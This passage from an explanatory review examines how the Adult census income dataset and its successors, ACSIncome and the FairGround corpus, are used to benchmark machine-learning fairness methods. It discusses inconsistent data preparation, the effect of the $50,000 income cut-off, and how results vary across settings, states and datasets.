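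Accuracy over ten splits was 0.4 points higher with Liu and colleagues' Cauchy-Schwarz penalty than with the HSIC penalty, a difference barely distinguishable from noise by this standard. The equal-opportunity gap was 16 points smaller with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, which is far too large a difference to be chance.

Reported accuracies on Adult differ by 17 points across only five papers. Chance alone can't produce that spread, since repeated runs vary by only a third of a point. Han and colleagues, who also found a 9-point spread on the German credit data, blame differences in how researchers prepared and split the data.

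Data preparation may not be the whole explanation either. Feldman and colleagues, whose paper is one of the five, reported balanced accuracy, which isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy. The papers also tested different fairness methods, some of which lower accuracy more than others. In any case, a reader can't tell which of two methods is more accurate by comparing one figure from each paper.

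### Settings can decide the winner

Even a benchmark that prepares the data identically for every method can favour some methods through its other settings. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran the seven methods from Han and colleagues' benchmark with different network sizes, batch sizes (how many people the network processes at a time) and learning rates (how far each training step moves the network's weights).

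On Adult, HSIC gave better trade-offs under the original settings, but under some other settings the prejudice remover and a penalty on the difference in average scores did equally well or better. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to train properly, while two adversarial methods gave good fairness scores. When Ganesh and colleagues compared only the best results each method could reach under any settings, several methods had similar trade-offs.

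This weakens the case for HSIC as the best method in general, but the choice of method may still matter. All seven methods act during training, so the experiment can't show whether tuning would make a pre-processing method competitive. Tuning also takes time, so a method that works under most settings is more useful than one that needs a long search.

How researchers prepare a dataset can affect a classifier's fairness even more than its accuracy. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined how 142 papers used 36 datasets. In half of the prediction experiments, neither the paper nor its code made clear which attributes the classifier had used. Among nine papers that used the bank marketing data, the study found seven versions of the task. Some papers used a different file, and others defined the sensitive attribute differently, for example by using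 different age cutoffs.

They trained 13 ordinary models on each version and ranked them. The rank correlation between two versions is 1 if the models come in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.75 for a measure of predictive performance but only 0.04 for the equalised-odds gap. Someone choosing the fairest model on one version would have learned almost nothing about which was fairest on another.

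Some of this reshuffling may be noise. On the bank data, the equalised-odds gap for Han and colleagues' network varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, while the best and worst of the 13 models differed by an average of 10 points. The parity gap between men and women on Adult is much more stable, so rankings based on it may be too, but the case study didn't include Adult.

### Why $50,000 is an unusual cut-off

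The problems so far concern how researchers test methods on Adult, but Ding and colleagues found one in the task itself. Adult's documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could have meant several Census Bureau products. They used the documentation of a closely related dataset to trace Adult to an annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, which has more than 400 variables.

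For each of Adult's 15 columns, they searched these variables for candidates, translated the survey's codes into Adult's, and checked whether every row in Adult had an exact counterpart in the survey. Thirteen columns matched exactly, and country of origin matched once they had recoded Russia and Guyana as unknown. They found no exact match for the remaining column, which is a statistical weight that the Census Bureau calculates rather than a fact about the person.

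The reconstruction has 49,531 rows, slightly more than Adult's 48,842, and includes each person's actual income, so researchers can change the $50,000 cut-off. In 1994 that cut-off was almost twice the median income of $26,000. It was the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women.

Few women in Adult are high earners, so a classifier can be very accurate for women while missing many of the high earners among them. A logistic regression trained on Adult is 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. Ding and colleagues call this atypical, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

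The figure for women implies an accuracy of about 81% for men. But predicting low income for everyone is already right for 88.6% of women and 68.8% of men. The logistic regression makes roughly 36% fewer errors than that rule for women and 40% fewer for men, so it is about equally useful for both. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy comes from the base rates.

Ding and colleagues then moved the income cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained a small gradient-boosting model at each value. They applied three methods that aim for demographic parity: learned fair representations, exponentiated gradient and post-processing. Enforcing parity lowered accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000.

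A simple model of incomes suggests why. Suppose the logarithms of men's and women's incomes follow bell curves of the same width. In Adult, 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women are above the income cut-off, which puts the centres of the two curves about 0.72 standard deviations apart. If the cut-off were halfway between the centres, 64% of men and 36% of women would be above it, a gap of 28 points instead of 19.9. Even a perfect classifier would then lose at least 9.1 points of accuracy to reach parity, instead of 6.5.

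Lowering the cut-off would widen the difference between the base rates but improve their ratio from 36% to 56%. A high cut-off therefore makes inequality look smaller if researchers measure it as a difference and larger if they use a ratio. This affects how Adult's results compare with those from other datasets, in addition to any difference in methods.

Two details complicate the comparison of cut-offs. When the cut-off is near the median income, predicting the same answer for everyone is right only about half the time, so a useful classifier has a larger advantage over that baseline to lose than it has on Adult. Losing 5 points of accuracy near the median may therefore be less serious than losing 5 points at $50,000. Ding and colleagues also chose the settings for learned fair representations at the $50,000 cut-off and kept them for the others, which may have made that method look worse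 at those other cut-offs.

The income cut-off also changes how much parity conflicts with equal opportunity. When exponentiated gradient enforced parity, the equal-opportunity gap grew steadily as the cut-off rose. In the bell-curve example, the men's base rate is 1.8 times the women's at the midpoint but 2.7 times at $50,000, so with equal positive rates, the higher cut-off leads the classifier to miss a larger share of the men who earn above it. The large equal-opportunity gaps that parity methods produce on Adult are therefore partly due to the choice of $50,000. Equal opportunity is also harder to measure at high cut-offs, because fewer people are in the positive class.

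### Adult and ACSIncome

Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome and four other prediction tasks as replacements for Adult. They kept the $50,000 cut-off for ACSIncome, but incomes had risen considerably by 2018, so the cut-off is closer to the middle of the distribution than in Adult. They also provided versions with other cut-offs.

Han and colleagues trained the same kind of unconstrained network on Adult and on a sample from ACSIncome. The table compares the results by sex. The two middle rows follow from the share of each class in their data.

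| | Adult | ACSIncome sample |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45,222 | 195,665 |
| Accuracy of the network | 85.35% | 82.30% |
| High earners | 24.8% | 41% |
| Accuracy of "low income" for everyone | 75.2% | 59% |
| Parity gap (points) | 16.67 | 9.10 |
| Lower positive rate / higher | 32.5% | 79.0% |
| Equal-opportunity gap (points) | 7.93 | 1.75 |

Without any fairness method, the network almost satisfies the four-fifths rule on the ACSIncome sample but falls far short of it on Adult. The parity gaps on the two datasets differ by more than ten times the standard deviation on either, so noise can't explain the difference.

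Reaching parity on the newer data should also remove a much smaller share of a model's accuracy advantage over predicting low income for everyone. By Kamiran and Calders's formula, closing the whole gap with random flips would lower accuracy by about 2.8 points on the ACSIncome sample and 3.8 on Adult. The network's advantage on the ACSIncome sample is 23 points, so it would lose about an eighth of it. On Adult, it would lose more than a third. Good methods lose less than random flips on both datasets, but an intervention that looks like it loses a lot of accuracy on Adult may lose an acceptable amount elsewhere.

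The lower relative cut-off helps explain the better ratio but not the smaller gap, because moving the cut-off towards the middle widens the gap in the bell-curve example. Pay differences between men and women probably narrowed between 1994 and 2018, and the two datasets also contain different attributes and cover different samples of people.

Results by race don't show the same improvement. Ding and colleagues found that the share of high earners correctly identified was 11.5 points higher for white people than for Black people on their reconstruction of Adult, and 14.8 points higher on ACSIncome. Han and colleagues, using their own sample and racial categories, found that the equal-opportunity gap fell from 8.8 to 6.2 points. Newer and larger data don't reliably reduce a gap, and whether it grows or shrinks can depend on how researchers define the groups.

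### Results also vary between states

ACSIncome covers all fifty states and Puerto Rico, so researchers can repeat the same experiment on many populations. Ding and colleagues tested the same three kinds of intervention across states, measuring parity between white and Black people. Learned fair representations reduced the gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Post-processing lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. A paper that tested only one state could therefore have reported a small or a large loss of accuracy for the same method, depending on the state.

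A classifier that satisfies parity in one state may also fail to do so in another. Ding and colleagues trained models in one state, adjusted the thresholds to reach parity there, and tested the adjusted models in the other 49. Both accuracy and the parity gap changed substantially, in either direction.

Thresholds that equalise positive rates in one population may not do so in another, because they are fitted to one distribution of scores. Suppose a pair of thresholds accepts 30% of white people and 30% of Black people in one state. If Black people have less access to well-paid occupations in a second state, a smaller share of them will reach the same threshold, and the gap in positive rates will reopen. Someone who moves a classifier to a new population has to measure the gap again and will probably have to refit the thresholds.

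Results varied less across years than across places. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on data from each later year through 2018, but their gaps stayed almost constant, with or without an intervention. But four years is a short period, and the comparison with Adult shows that this stability doesn't extend back to 1994.

An organisation that works across the country must also decide whether to enforce parity nationally or separately in each state. With one national model and one pair of thresholds, accuracy was 79.2% and the gap was 0.3 points. With separate models and thresholds for each state, accuracy was 80.2% and the national gap was 0.6 points in Black people's favour.

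This gain came from training separate state models rather than from local thresholds, since the unconstrained models improved by about as much, from 81.7% to 82.8%. Parity lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount in both cases, 2.5 points nationally and 2.6 points with the state models.

Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat threshold adjustment applied to the best unconstrained model on their new datasets. Cruz and Hardt later found the same on five tasks from the American Community Survey, though for equal error rates rather than demographic parity.

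### Testing on 44 datasets

ACSIncome still concerns American incomes, so good results on it are weak evidence about loans, medicine or schools. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGround, a corpus of 44 tabular datasets. Combining the datasets with their available sensitive attributes gives 136 test cases. The accompanying software downloads and prepares each dataset in a standard way, which removes one cause of disagreements between papers. However, nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States.

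The researchers ran seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression on every test case, with five random splits each, for 5,440 models in total. The methods included learned fair representations, the disparate impact remover, grid search and group-specific thresholds. No method was consistently best. Learned fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their rankings varied considerably between test cases, and learned fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

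Many interventions changed a score by at most 1 point compared with the plain logistic regression. Simson and colleagues say popular methods are ineffective in these cases. That may be too harsh, because a method can't narrow a gap that was tiny to begin with. Han and colleagues had already found that several popular datasets, including German credit, have gaps too small or unstable for testing fairness methods. Ganesh and colleagues' results also suggest that some methods might have done better with more tuning. Simson and colleagues call their own results illustrative, not a definitive benchmark.

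The corpus is more useful for finding out when a method works. The researchers trained random forests to predict each method's effect on equalised odds from the dataset's properties. One property was influential for every method: how well the other attributes predict the sensitive one. The difference in base rates between groups was critical for some methods but negligible for others.

Adult is unusual because many people's sex can be guessed from their household relationships and the groups' base rates differ by a factor of 2.7. Its results are more likely to carry over to data that shares these properties than to data where the sensitive attribute is hard to guess or the groups have similar base rates. The corpus experiment measured equalised odds, so these properties may not matter to the same extent for demographic parity.

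### Do researchers still use Adult?

Adult remained common after Ding and colleagues published new census tasks to replace it. Simson and colleagues counted the datasets used in fairness papers and found that Adult's share was 30.0% in papers up to 2021 and 20.3% at two major conferences in 2023. It still ranked first in 2023, followed by the new tasks at 15.6%. The 2023 figures rest on only 13 uses of Adult and 10 of the new tasks, and the two samples cover somewhat different kinds of research, so the decline is uncertain, though the rapid adoption of the new tasks is clearer.

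Papers from 2026 still use Adult. *FairRF* (2026) tests its method on Adult and four other established datasets. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) takes all six of its tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset. *FairSplit* (2026) uses Adult as one of its two tabular datasets. None of the three uses ACSIncome.

Other researchers have changed their practice. Narla replaced Adult with data from the American Community Survey, citing the criticism by Ding and colleagues. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, studied how anonymising data affects fairness. They used Adult together with ACSIncome and COMPAS, and varied the cut-off that defines the positive class.

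Adult is worth keeping as one test among several. Ding and colleagues praise the Census Bureau's survey methods and documentation, which rest on decades of experience. Some alternatives are much worse. According to Simson and colleagues, 10 of 22 papers that used the German credit data claimed to extract people's sex from a column that doesn't contain the necessary information. Adult records sex directly, and its parity gap is large and stable enough for measuring a method's effect.

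Testing on Adult also lets researchers compare new methods with more than a decade of earlier work, some of which is still a common reference point. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that they mentioned reweighing more than any other fairness method, in 13 cases. But the comparison is useful only if researchers rerun the older methods on the same prepared data, since accuracies copied from earlier papers aren't comparable. The reconstructed version of Adult has almost the same people and attributes, so researchers can also repeat an old experiment at the $50,000 income threshold and then check whether its conclusion holds at $25,000.
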